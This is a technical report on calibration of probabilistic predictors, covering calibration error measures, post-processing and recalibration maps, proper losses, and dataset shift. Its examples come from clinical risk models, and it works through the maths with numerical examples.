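# Calibration, invariance and the post-processing of predictions

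## Calibrated predictions and what can be adjusted after training

A probabilistic prediction assigns a probability to an event, such as a 60% chance of rain or a 0.9 probability that a patient has a disease. Predictions are calibrated if these probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, of 100 events to which a calibrated forecaster assigns a probability of 0.6, about 60 happen. Höltgen (2026) notes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that a user can therefore estimate how many events will happen, but not which ones.

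Calibration is an old idea in weather forecasting. It matters in machine learning because many trained models lack it (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023, *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*) and because the fault is often easy to correct. Users can leave the model unchanged and replace each of its outputs with an adjusted value, a step known as post-processing, which needs only a set of cases with known outcomes. How much post-processing can correct depends on what information the adjustment uses and on whether new cases resemble the old ones.

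### Predictors, level sets and calibration

A predictor is a function f that takes an input x, such as a patient's record, and returns a number f(x), here usually the probability that a yes/no outcome y equals 1. Ideally, f(x) would be the true probability for patients with that record, but the data contain only the outcomes, ill or not ill. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give this as the reason it is hard even to define what makes a prediction correct.

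Calibration asks for something that data can check. All the inputs that receive the same prediction v form a level set of f. The predictor is calibrated when the average outcome on every level set equals the prediction:

E[Y | f(X) = v] = v, for every value v that f returns.

(The capitals stand for the input and outcome of a case drawn at random.) This is weaker than knowing each patient's true risk, but it is enough to act on. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true probability of rain would carry the umbrella whenever it was at least 0.1. Gopalan and Hu show that someone with only a calibrated forecast should use the same threshold, and that no other rule based on the forecast alone does better. The restriction to a given forecast matters because two calibrated forecasters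 can give different probabilities of rain for tomorrow, such as 60% and 30%, if they sort days into different level sets.

### One score in two hospitals

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of being ill. The true rate of illness among such patients is 0.85 in one hospital and 0.95 in another. The example doesn't specify the number of patients, but if each hospital has 1,000, then 1,800 of the 2,000 are ill, or exactly 0.9. The score is therefore perfectly calibrated on the pooled data, even though it is too high for the first hospital and too low for the second.

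The pooled agreement also depends on how many patients each hospital contributes, because calibration is always relative to a particular mixture of cases. If the first hospital contributes 3,000 such patients and the second 1,000, the pooled rate drops to 0.875 and the same score now looks too high, even though the predictor and each hospital's illness rate are unchanged.

Wald and colleagues treat the gap between hospitals as a warning sign. The features that led the classifier to predict 0.9 seem to mean different things in the two hospitals, so the classifier may be relying on a spurious feature, meaning an input whose relation to the outcome changes from one source of data to another. Their example is the marks that technicians put on X-rays, which can be associated with lung cancer in one hospital but not in the next. The gap doesn't prove that the classifier relies on a spurious feature,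 because the same two rates could appear without any such marks if one hospital receives sicker patients in some way that the records don't capture.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the absolute difference between the prediction and the observed frequency, averaged over the level sets and weighted by the number of cases in each. If every patient had a score of 0.9 and the hospitals had equal numbers of patients, the ECE would be 0 on the pooled data and 0.05 within each hospital.

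ECE can misrepresent a predictor because a tiny change in the predictions can change the ECE greatly. Gopalan and Hu show this with two cases, one whose outcome is always 0 and one whose outcome is always 1. A predictor that gives 0.5 for both is calibrated, with an ECE of 0. If the predictions change to 0.499 and 0.501 respectively, each case has its own level set, on which the prediction is off by 0.499, so the ECE jumps to 0.499. An alternative is the smooth calibration error, which is the largest correlation between the residual y − f(x) and any function of the prediction that stays between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction (a 1-Lipschitz function). Such a function must take similar values at 0.499 and 0.501, so the smooth error in this example is about 0.0005.

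### Why calibration is not enough

A predictor can pass every one of these tests and still be useless. For example, a predictor that ignores the patient and always returns the average outcome has a single level set containing everybody, so the average outcome on that set equals the prediction. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020), a paper on medical predictions, makes the same point for several diagnoses at once: a model that always reports how common each diagnosis is has perfect calibration but gives a doctor no information about the individual patient.

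What the constant prediction lacks is sharpness, which is how far the predictions differ from one another. Sun and colleagues make this precise as the variance of the observed rates across level sets, Var(E[Y | f(X)]); for a calibrated predictor this is simply the variance of its predictions. They then split the expected squared error into three parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = Var(Y) − sharpness + miscalibration.

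Here miscalibration is the average squared distance between the prediction and the true rate on its level set. Var(Y) depends only on the outcomes, so no predictor can change it.

Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 0.9 risk and half have a 0.1 risk, so that Var(Y) is 0.25. A constant prediction of 0.5 is calibrated but has zero sharpness, and its expected squared error is 0.25. A predictor that reports 0.9 for the first group and 0.1 for the second is also calibrated, but it has a sharpness of 0.16 and an error of 0.09. An overconfident predictor that reports 0.99 and 0.01 is miscalibrated, which adds 0.0081 to the error, but the total of 0.0981 is still far below the constant prediction's error. The clinic therefore could not choose among these predictors by calibration alone. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the standard advice from the forecasting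 literature to seek the sharpest predictions subject to calibration.

Squared error can rank the three because it is a proper loss. A loss is a penalty for predicting q when the outcome is y, and it is proper if its expected value is lowest when q is the true probability. Cross-entropy, also known as logarithmic loss, is proper too, but the absolute difference |y − q| is not. For a patient whose true risk is 0.85, predicting 0.85 gives an expected absolute difference of 0.255, while predicting 1 gives only 0.15.

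The constant prediction is not even safe across hospitals. If the overall illness rates differ, no single number can equal both.

### Three kinds of post-processing

Claims about what post-processing can do are easy to misread, because the word covers adjustments that use quite different information.

The simplest adjustment is a recalibration map, a function k that replaces each score f(x) with k(f(x)). Once k has been fitted, applying it requires only the scores, not the patients' records. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* describes a typical use. Clinical risk models at two hospitals gave average risks above the observed event rates, and the researchers corrected them with Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a fitted S-shaped curve. If the curve is rising, it changes the scores but keeps the patients in the same order.

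That is often the right repair, since a model can rank patients well and still get the probabilities wrong. In *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model for Postoperative In-Hospital Mortality*, researchers trained a model of death after surgery on each of two databases and tested it on the other. A patient who died had a higher score than a patient who survived in about 91% of pairs in one direction and 88% in the other. The calibration slope, which should be 1 and is lower when predictions are too extreme, was 0.28 and 0.49. The models also had slopes of only 0.35 and 0.40 on data from their own databases, so the move between databases was not the main cause.

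A recalibration map cannot correct the predictions at both hospitals, because it assigns the same number to every patient with a score of 0.9. It can leave the prediction wrong by 0.05 at each hospital, or make it right at one and wrong by 0.1 at the other.

An environment-specific adjustment also takes into account where the case comes from. It can turn 0.9 into 0.85 in the first hospital and 0.95 in the second, which solves the problem for those two. But it requires a source label for every prediction and existing outcome data from that source, so there is no adjustment for a patient from a third hospital without such data. European cardiologists use this approach. The SCORE2 working group and ESC Cardiovascular Risk Collaboration (2021), in *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms*, built a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk from 677,684 people in 13 countries and recalibrated it to four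 regions of Europe, using regional event rates and average levels of the risk factors. A 50-year-old male smoker with a given blood pressure and cholesterol has an estimated risk of 5.9% in a low-risk country and 14.0% in a very-high-risk one. SMART2, a related score for patients who already have cardiovascular disease, uses an even simpler adjustment. According to *Estimation of recurrent atherosclerotic cardiovascular event risk*, its developers multiplied the baseline event rate by a single constant for each region.

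An input-dependent adjustment uses the record x as well as the score. It might raise a 0.9 for patients over 70 and lower it for everyone else. It needs the full input at prediction time but no hospital label, so it can be applied to patients from a new hospital. However, it can correct the error between hospitals only as far as the records contain information about the causes of that error. Two patients with identical records still get identical predictions. The adjustment's use of x must also be limited, since otherwise fitting it would amount to training a second model. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, work with a chosen class of grouping functions, which mark or weight the cases over which calibration has to hold. Calibration under every function in the class is called multicalibration.

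With 1,000 patients per hospital, the pooled score of 0.9 has no post-processing gap, meaning that no recalibration map can lower its expected loss. But an adjustment that also uses the patient's hospital lowers the expected squared error by 0.0025 per patient. Whether post-processing can improve this predictor therefore depends on which adjustments are allowed.

### When the data change

Each hospital in the example is an environment, meaning a source of data with its own distribution of inputs and outcomes. A country, a demographic group or a period of time can also be an environment. Environments can differ in two ways that matter for the rest of this report.

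Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the probability of the outcome given the inputs stays fixed. For example, *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* describes falling smoking rates as a source of slow change in a hospital's patients, and Wald and colleagues assume that the effect of smoking on lung cancer does not vary by hospital. A model that predicts the correct risk for both smokers and non-smokers then stays correct as their proportions change, but a cruder model that puts both groups in one level set becomes miscalibrated.

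Under concept shift, the chance of the outcome given the inputs changes. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis-warning model because it had begun to raise spurious alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the hospital committee responsible, explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the Covid-19 pandemic had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert rose from 9% three weeks before the first local Covid-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of alerts per day rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Because an alert depends only on the inputs, the increase shows that the inputs changed but doesn't establish concept shift on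 its own. The claim that the relation between fever and sepsis also changed rests on the clinicians' judgment.

Whether a change counts as a shift in the mix of patients or as concept shift also depends on which variables are recorded. If the sepsis model had received a Covid-19 test result as an input, much of the same disruption might have counted as a change in the mix of patients. Wu and colleagues list missing variables among the causes of concept shift, along with confounding and spurious correlation.

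The example of the two hospitals raises three questions, and their order matters. When does adjusting a predictor's outputs make it calibrated, and how can anyone tell that no adjustment is left to make? If a predictor is calibrated in each hospital separately, when does that amount to invariance, meaning that the same prediction has the same average outcome in every environment? How much of that calibration still holds in a third hospital, where the patients are different or their records relate differently to their illnesses?

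## Why a calibrated predictor cannot be improved by remapping its scores

No recalibration map could lower the expected loss of the pooled score of 0.9 in the two-hospital example, because that score was already calibrated on the pooled data. The same holds for every predictor, and it holds in both directions. Call a loss strictly proper if the true probability is the only prediction with the lowest expected loss; squared loss and cross-entropy both qualify. Write ℓ(y, q) for the loss from predicting q when the outcome is y. Then, for any strictly proper loss, f is calibrated if and only if

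E[ℓ(Y, f(X))] ≤ E[ℓ(Y, k(f(X)))] for every map k from [0, 1] to [0, 1].

The proof applies to each level set of f separately, that is, to the cases that share a prediction v. Among these cases, the outcome is 1 at rate r(v) = E[Y | f(X) = v]. A map must replace v with the same number for all of them, and r(v) gives the lowest expected loss because the loss is proper. The best map is therefore k(v) = r(v). If f is calibrated, r(v) already equals v, so no map lowers the loss on any level set or on average. If f is not calibrated, r(v) differs from v for a positive share of the cases, and k strictly lowers the expected loss on those cases while leaving the rest unchanged.

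This form of the statement comes from *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) by Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues. They knew of no earlier version but credited a close precursor, *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra. Foster and Vohra characterised calibration by the absence of swap regret, which is the loss a forecaster could have avoided by replacing every prediction of one value with some other value. They used squared loss and maps that change a single value.

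### A worked example

Suppose a predictor returns only 0.2 and 0.8, equally often, and the event happens in 30% of the cases scored 0.2 and 60% of those scored 0.8. The expected squared loss is 0.22 for the first group and 0.28 for the second, an average of 0.25. The best map sends 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.8 to 0.6, which reduces the losses to 0.21 and 0.24, an average of 0.225.

The gain of 0.025 is the average of 0.1² and 0.2². This is the miscalibration term in the decomposition of squared error given earlier, and the map removes all of it while leaving the sharpness at 0.0225. Always predicting the overall rate of 0.45 would give a loss of 0.2475, so the map turns a predictor that was slightly worse than this constant into one that is clearly better.

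The same map is best for every proper loss, so whoever recalibrates the predictor doesn't need to know which proper loss its users care about. For example, the map lowers cross-entropy from 0.708 to 0.642.

### When calibration is only approximate

Trained predictors are never exactly calibrated, so the equivalence needs a quantitative version. The amount by which the best map lowers the loss is an unstable measure because, like the expected calibration error, it can change sharply when the predictions barely change. In the earlier example, two cases have predictions 0.499 and 0.501 and outcomes 0 and 1. An unrestricted map can send these predictions to 0 and 1, which reduces the squared loss from 0.249 to 0, even though both predictions are within 0.001 of the calibrated value 0.5.

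Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only maps of the form k(v) = v + η(v), where the adjustment η is 1-Lipschitz, like the functions that define the smooth calibration error. They define the post-processing gap, pGap, as the largest fall in expected squared loss that such a map can bring. In the case of 0.499 and 0.501, an allowed map can at most double the distance between the two predictions, so the gap is only about 0.001. Their main theorem ties this gap to the smooth error, smCE:

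smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2 smCE.

Both halves follow from expanding a square. Writing f for f(X) and η for η(f(X)), the loss after the adjustment is

E[(Y − f − η)²] = E[(Y − f)²] − 2E[(Y − f)η] + E[η²].

The loss therefore falls by 2E[(Y − f)η] − E[η²]. By definition, the correlation E[(Y − f)η] is at most smCE. Since E[η²] is never negative, the loss falls by at most 2 smCE, which is the upper bound.

For the lower bound, take any 1-Lipschitz η with values between −1 and 1, and let β be its correlation with the residual. Adjust the prediction by βη, since adjusting by all of η might overshoot. This reduces the loss by 2β² − β²E[η²], which is at least β² because η² never exceeds 1. If an adjusted prediction lands outside the interval from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearer end brings it closer to the outcome. Since β can be arbitrarily close to smCE, the gap is at least smCE².

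For the scores 0.2 and 0.8, the residuals average +0.1 and −0.2. The function that best detects these errors would be +1 at 0.2 and −1 at 0.8, but a 1-Lipschitz function can change by only 0.6 between those scores. The best 1-Lipschitz choice is −0.4 at 0.2 and −1 at 0.8, which gives a smooth calibration error of ½(−0.04 + 0.2) = 0.08. The ideal map adjusts the scores by +0.1 and −0.2. This adjustment changes by 0.3 over a distance of 0.6, which is within the Lipschitz limit, so the gap is the full 0.025. That lies between the required bounds of 0.08² = 0.0064 and 2 × 0.08 = 0.16.

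The proof uses a cruder adjustment, which moves the scores to 0.168 and 0.72. This makes the first score worse, but the loss still falls by 0.009.

Neither bound can be tightened in general. If every prediction is 0.5 + ε and the true rate is 0.5, then smCE is ε and the gap is exactly ε². At the other extreme, the predictions 0.499 and 0.501 have a gap of about twice their smCE. Because the lower bound is quadratic in smCE, smCE could be as large as 0.01 even if the best allowed map improves the squared loss by only 0.0001.

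### Why cross-entropy needs an adjustment on the logit

The theorem fails if its loss is simply replaced with cross-entropy, which most classifiers are trained on. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally common inputs, whose true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, and a predictor that returns ε and 1 − ε for a small ε. Each prediction is off by less than 0.1, and the smooth calibration error approaches 0.05 as ε shrinks. But in one case out of ten the outcome contradicts a nearly certain prediction, and the cross-entropy for that case is ln(1/ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. Remapping the predictions to 0.1 and 0.9 can therefore reduce the loss by an arbitrarily large amount.

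The remedy is to adjust the logit, t = ln(v/(1 − v)), which maps probabilities onto the whole number line. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns a logit back into a probability. As a function of the logit, cross-entropy equals ln(1 + e^t) − yt. Its slope is never steeper than 1, so moving the logit by at most 4 changes the loss by at most 4, however extreme the prediction was. Adjusting the logit also suits neural networks, which usually compute a logit and apply the sigmoid last, so any extra layers would go before the sigmoid.

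The new gap, pGap*, allows 1-Lipschitz adjustments of the logit that are no larger than 4. The matching smooth error, smCE*, correlates the residual with functions of the logit that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1/4, the steepest slope of the sigmoid. The bounds become

2(smCE*)² ≤ pGap* ≤ 4 smCE*, with smCE ≤ smCE*.

In the example with ε, smCE* approaches 0.1 and the gap approaches 0.4, so the gap meets the upper bound in the limit. For the scores 0.2 and 0.8, smCE* is about 0.085 and the gap is 0.066, which lies between the bounds of 0.014 and 0.339.

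Other proper losses work the same way. The quantity to adjust is the difference between the losses under the two outcomes, ℓ(0, v) − ℓ(1, v), which is the logit for cross-entropy. The general theorem requires only that the probability change at a limited rate as this difference changes.

### Does training on a proper loss give calibration?

A model trained on a proper loss can still be miscalibrated. The user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, claimed that logistic regression is calibrated because its loss is proper, but Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample. Half of the cases have outcome 0 and an input x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have outcome 1 and x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of outcome 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

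Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve to these three steps. The curve with the lowest cross-entropy is approximately 1/(1 + e^(−1.45x)), which rises from 0.19 to 0.81 across the middle stretch. Half of all cases fall there, and the true rate of the event is 0.5 at every score in that stretch. A score of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a true rate of 0.5, and a score of 0.85 to a true rate of 1. More data would not help, because this is already the best such curve for the whole population.

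The constant prediction 0.5 belongs to the same family of curves and is perfectly calibrated, but minimising the loss selects the miscalibrated curve because it is more informative and has a lower cross-entropy. A three-step map would turn that curve's scores into the true probabilities, but logistic regression can't apply one because its logit must be linear in x. Platt scaling that only shifts and stretches the logit wouldn't help either, because the fit has already chosen the best shift and stretch.

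The model with the lowest loss in a family is calibrated if remapping its predictions always gives another model in the family. Decision trees of a given shape meet this condition, because a tree sorts cases into leaves and assigns each leaf a number, and remapping changes only the numbers. If a tree has the lowest loss among all trees of its shape, no remapping can improve it, and by the equivalence between calibration and not being improvable this way, it is calibrated.

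Błasiok and colleagues extend this to training with a penalty for complexity. Suppose a family of predictors is closed under the allowed maps, so that remapping any member gives another member. Suppose also that remapping raises a complexity measure μ by at most 1. Now choose the f that minimises

E[(Y − f(X))²] + λμ(f).

The post-processing gap of this f is at most λ, and its smooth calibration error is at most √λ. The first bound holds because k(f) is also in the family and f is the minimiser, so the objective at f is no larger than at k(f). The penalty at k(f) is at most λμ(f) + λ, so after cancelling λμ(f), the squared loss of f exceeds that of k(f) by at most λ. With λ = 0.01, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1.

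### Neural networks and regularised training

This may explain why many large neural networks are well calibrated after training, even though their predictions are far from the true probabilities and nobody has recalibrated them. A few extra layers can compute a simple map of the score. If such a map would noticeably lower the loss, a larger or longer-trained network would probably have reached that lower loss already, and the developers would have kept that network.

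Błasiok and colleagues present this as a heuristic, and in one version as speculation. They have no proof that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches such a point on realistic data. The heuristic is consistent with the poor calibration of an earlier generation of image classifiers. Those networks fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so remapping their scores could give no improvement on the training data but a large one on new data. With a very large training set, the losses on training data and new data nearly coincide. This explanation is plausible, but it was offered after the pattern was known, and it would be more convincing if it had been used to predict which networks turn out miscalibrated.

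Two papers from 2025 replace parts of the heuristic with theorems about finite training sets. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) studies a standard penalty, λ times the squared size of the fitted function. If the family is closed under the allowed maps, the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most √(λ + err), where err is the gap between the objective value reached in training and the best possible value. The paper also examines whether closure holds for several kernel methods, which predict from weighted similarities to the training cases. It holds for the Laplace kernel with one input variable but not with two or more, and it fails for the widely used Gaussian kernel regardless of the number of inputs.

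The single-input case is still useful because a recalibration map has only one input, the score. The bound on new data is then √λ plus a term that shrinks like 1/√(nλ), where n is the number of training cases, so a stronger penalty hurts the fit but helps the model generalise. Balancing the two terms puts λ at around 1/√n, which makes the bound shrink like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Fujisawa and Futami also prove a weaker bound that doesn't need closure. With the same balancing, it shrinks like n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data. In their experiments with kernel logistic regression, the smooth error approached zero under an extremely strong penalty, but only because the model predicted close to the overall rate for every case.

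Futami and Nitanda (2025) observe in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* that the residual y − f(x) is also the direction in which the prediction must move to reduce squared loss, up to a constant factor, and the direction in which the logit must move to reduce cross-entropy. Boosting methods, which build a model by repeatedly adding small corrections, follow this direction at every step. For boosted trees, the smallest training error smCE* reached within T rounds is at most a constant divided by T + 2.

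However, the conditions are restrictive. The trees must be at least as deep as the number of input variables, so 20 variables would require trees with up to about a million leaves and an even larger training set. Futami and Nitanda acknowledge that much shallower trees often do well in practice. Their results for kernel boosting and two-layer networks instead assume that the model can separate positive from negative training cases by a clear margin. This is a strange assumption for calibration, which matters most when similar cases have different outcomes.

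### A tiny calibration error can still ruin a decision

The theorems so far cover only certain maps and losses, and those restrictions matter to anyone who acts on a prediction. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on the half of days when it stays dry and 49.99% on the half when it rains. The forecasts are within 0.0001 of a calibrated 50%, and the smooth calibration error is about 0.00005. But someone who takes an umbrella exactly when the forecast exceeds 50% makes the wrong choice every day.

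Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, express the same problem as a loss that is 0 if the prediction is on the correct side of one half and 1 otherwise. This loss is proper but not strictly proper, because all predictions on the correct side have the same expected loss. The rain forecaster has an expected loss of 1, and the map k(v) = 1 − v reduces it to 0 by swapping the two forecasts. Squared loss falls by only 0.0002 under the same map, because it has no jump at one half.

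Users can't tell the original forecaster from the reversed one by the smooth calibration error, because it is almost the same for both. Hartline and colleagues therefore also consider the calibration decision loss, which Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu introduced in 2024. This loss is the most anyone could gain by remapping the predictions before acting on them, in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. The umbrella decision, with a payoff of 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, shows that the forecaster's decision loss is 1, the worst possible value.

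Unlike the smooth error, the ECE limits this loss, which is at most twice the ECE. Suppose the prediction is v and the true rate is r. At v, the best action for r has no higher expected payoff than the best action for v. The first action's advantage over the second changes with the probability at a rate of at most 2, so at r it is at most 2|r − v|. Hartline and colleagues state the bound without the factor of 2, but that version fails in their own rain example, where the ECE is 0.5001 and the decision loss is 1.

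### Adding noise to the predictions

The repair is surprisingly simple. Add a random number z, drawn evenly from between −σ and σ, to each prediction, and cut the result off at 0 and 1. Gopalan and colleagues prove that for every proper loss with values between −1 and 1, and every map k, remapping the noisy predictions lowers the expected loss by at most a constant times

σ + smCE/σ.

With σ = √smCE, the possible gain is of order √smCE.

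Suppose the outcomes were drawn with exactly the noisy probabilities. The noisy predictor would then be perfect, and no map could improve it. Returning to the real outcomes changes the expected loss by a term of order σ plus a term of order smCE/σ. The first term arises because the noise distorts the predictions. The second arises because averaging over the noise turns even a loss with a sudden jump into a function whose slope is at most of order 1/σ, and the smooth calibration error limits how strongly the residual can correlate with such a function.

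In the rain example, noise with σ = 0.01 puts the forecast on the wrong side of 50% on 50.5% of days, instead of every day. Someone who uses the forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella now does about as well as guessing. The best map of the noisy forecasts would still be wrong on 49.5% of days, so the possible gain from remapping has dropped from 1 to 0.01.

But noise has the same effect on a helpful forecaster's predictions. If the 50.01% days had been the rainy ones, the original forecasts would have led to the right choice every time, and the noise would have destroyed that advantage. The user gains forecasts they can take at face value but can lose nearly all the information in the originals.

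Gopalan and colleagues also show that their bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor, and that the comparison must be with maps of the noisy predictions, because a map of the original predictions can still do far better, as the reversed rain forecast does.

Hartline and colleagues reach a similar result from the distance to calibration, which is the average absolute change needed to turn a predictor into the nearest calibrated one. If the distance is ε, adding suitable noise reduces both the ECE and the decision loss to order √ε, and no other method that adjusts the predictions one at a time has a better guarantee. For forecasters who make T predictions in sequence while an adversary chooses the outcomes, they conclude that methods targeting the decision loss directly can reduce it to about 1/√T, but starting from a small distance and adding noise cannot guarantee better than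 order T^(−1/3). For a million predictions, ignoring constants and logarithms, these bounds are 0.001 and 0.01.

### What a sample of predictions can reveal

To know whether an adjustment is still worth making, one has to estimate one of these quantities from data, usually a list of predictions and outcomes. The smooth calibration error is the easy one to estimate, since an estimate from n fresh cases is typically off by an amount of order 1/√n, however many different values the predictor returns. Gopalan and Hu say that a measure of calibration should support good decisions, be efficient to estimate, be stable under small changes in the predictions, and extend beyond yes/no outcomes. The smooth calibration error has the first three properties, though the first only approximately, as the rain example shows, and they know of no measure with all four.

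ECE and the decision loss are hard to estimate from such a list because they depend on the true rate at each prediction value. If a predictor gives nearly every case its own value, most level sets contain a single outcome, which is far too little to estimate the rate. Users therefore can't get good estimates of the measures that protect their decisions.

The true distance to calibration is even harder to estimate, and for some predictors no amount of this data is enough. Gopalan and colleagues use a predictor that returns 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε equally often, where the event happens half the time at either score. Suppose first that there are only two kinds of case, each with a true probability of 0.5. Then the only calibrated predictor is the constant 0.5, which is at a distance of ε from the original predictor.

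Suppose instead that the inputs determine every outcome. One can then swap a few cases without the event from the upper group for an equal number with the event from the lower group, until the rates are 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε. This changes the predictions for a fraction ε of the cases by 2ε each, a total distance of 2ε². With ε = 0.01, the distance is 0.01 in the first situation and 0.0002 in the second. The list of predictions and outcomes is the same in both, so one needs the inputs to tell them apart.

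Such a list of predictions and outcomes determines the lower distance, which is the smallest distance to calibration among all situations that would produce the list. The smooth calibration error is always within a factor of two of the lower distance. The list also determines the upper distance, which is the largest among those situations. But Gopalan and colleagues prove that estimating the upper distance much more accurately than the smooth error allows can require a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of distinct predictions.

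## How recalibration maps are fitted and how they fail on new data

The best recalibration map replaces each score with the true rate of the event at that score. Users have to estimate these rates from cases with known outcomes, each of which has a score and an outcome of 0 or 1. They should use held-out cases, which the model did not see in training, because a model usually looks better on its training data than on new cases. The standard methods differ in which maps they allow, but each chooses the allowed map with the lowest proper loss on the held-out cases, since the map with the lowest expected loss calibrates the predictor.

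### Four standard methods

Histogram binning divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, for example ten of equal width. It replaces every score in a bin with the share of the bin's held-out cases in which the event happened, which is the constant with the lowest squared loss on those cases. The result is a step function with one parameter per bin. The steps do not have to rise, so a bin of higher scores can get a lower probability than the bin below it.

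Isotonic regression minimises squared loss over all maps that never decrease. The usual algorithm sorts the cases by score and starts with each outcome as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is lower than the one before it, the algorithm pools the two groups and gives them their average, weighted by the number of cases. It repeats this until the estimates never fall. With six cases, the steps are:

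| Score | Outcome | After first pooling | After second pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outcomes fall from 1 to 0 between the scores 0.3 and 0.4, so these two cases get their average, 1/2. The next estimate, 0, is below 1/2, so that case joins the group and all three get 1/3. The average squared loss on the six cases drops from 0.187 to 0.111. The output is again a step function, but the data determine the steps. It takes three values here and can take as many as there are distinct scores in the sample.

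Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for classifiers whose scores were not probabilities, fits a smooth curve instead. In the form that Afrin and Shihab (2026) use in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, the map is

k(v) = σ(a · logit(v) + b),

where σ is the sigmoid function. The fit chooses the two parameters a and b to minimise cross-entropy on the held-out cases. The slope a stretches or compresses the logits, and b shifts them all by the same amount.

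Temperature scaling divides the logit by a single parameter, the temperature T, which is also chosen to minimise cross-entropy. This is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. Chuan Guo and co-authors made it the standard correction for neural networks in 2017, after finding that the image classifiers of the time were overconfident. A temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). A score of 0.5 does not change at any temperature.

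Platt scaling's second parameter helps with the earlier predictor, which returned 0.2 and 0.8 when the true rates were 0.3 and 0.6. Platt scaling can reproduce both rates exactly, with a ≈ 0.45 and b ≈ −0.22. Under temperature scaling, the outputs for 0.2 and 0.8 must sum to 1, so the best it can do is 0.35 and 0.65. That still lowers the squared loss from 0.25 to 0.2275, most of the way to the best possible map's 0.225.

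### What an increasing map cannot change

Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling when a is positive. In a yes/no problem, such a map keeps all scores in the same order, so a model that ranks sick patients below healthy ones will still do so after recalibration. The map therefore preserves AUROC, the probability that a random case with the event scores higher than a random case without it, counting ties as half. Afrin and Shihab prove this by noting that each comparison between two cases comes out the same before and after the map.

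With three or more classes, temperature scaling keeps the most probable class for each case but can change which of two cases has the higher confidence.

Recalibration can change decisions if the threshold stays fixed. Suppose a clinic treats every patient with a score of at least 0.8. If recalibration with a temperature of 2 lowers a patient's score from 0.9 to 0.75, that patient no longer gets treatment. If the clinic lowered its threshold to 2/3, which is what 0.8 becomes after recalibration, it would treat exactly the same patients.

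A fixed threshold makes sense if the recalibrated probabilities are right for the new cases. Afrin and Shihab tested this with language models that judge whether another model's answer is correct. They accepted an answer if the judge's confidence was at least 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on other kinds of task reduced the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and increased the expected loss from the decisions, even though it had improved the judges' probabilities on average.

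### Merged scores and small samples

Histogram binning and isotonic regression can map several scores to the same value, which reduces sharpness if the true rates at those scores differ. Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of cases with scores of 0.62 and 0.68, whose true rates are 0.5 and 0.7. With unlimited data, the bin's value is 0.6. This is calibrated, but the expected squared loss for these cases is 0.01 higher than if each score were mapped to its own true rate.

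With little data, merging can still be better. Estimating a rate r from n cases adds r(1 − r)/n to the expected squared loss, and two separate estimates each have only half of the bin's cases. In this example, the two options have equal expected loss at 22 cases. With fewer, the noise in the separate estimates does more harm than the sharpness lost by merging. Narrow bins, like any flexible map, therefore require many held-out cases.

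The isotonic fit to the six cases shows how bad overfitting can be. It gives a probability of 0 to a score of 0.1 because of one patient, and a probability of 1 to scores of 0.7 and 0.9 because of two. If a later patient with a score of 0.1 turns out to be ill, the cross-entropy is infinite. The fit is perfectly calibrated on the original six cases by construction, since each step equals the observed rate, so the problem can be detected only on new cases.

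Even the two parameters of Platt scaling can be too many to fit on a small sample. Afrin and Shihab fitted it on 24 cases at a time, and in about a fifth of the fits the slope a was below 0.01. A map with a slope that small gives almost every case the same probability, so it discards nearly all the information in the scores.

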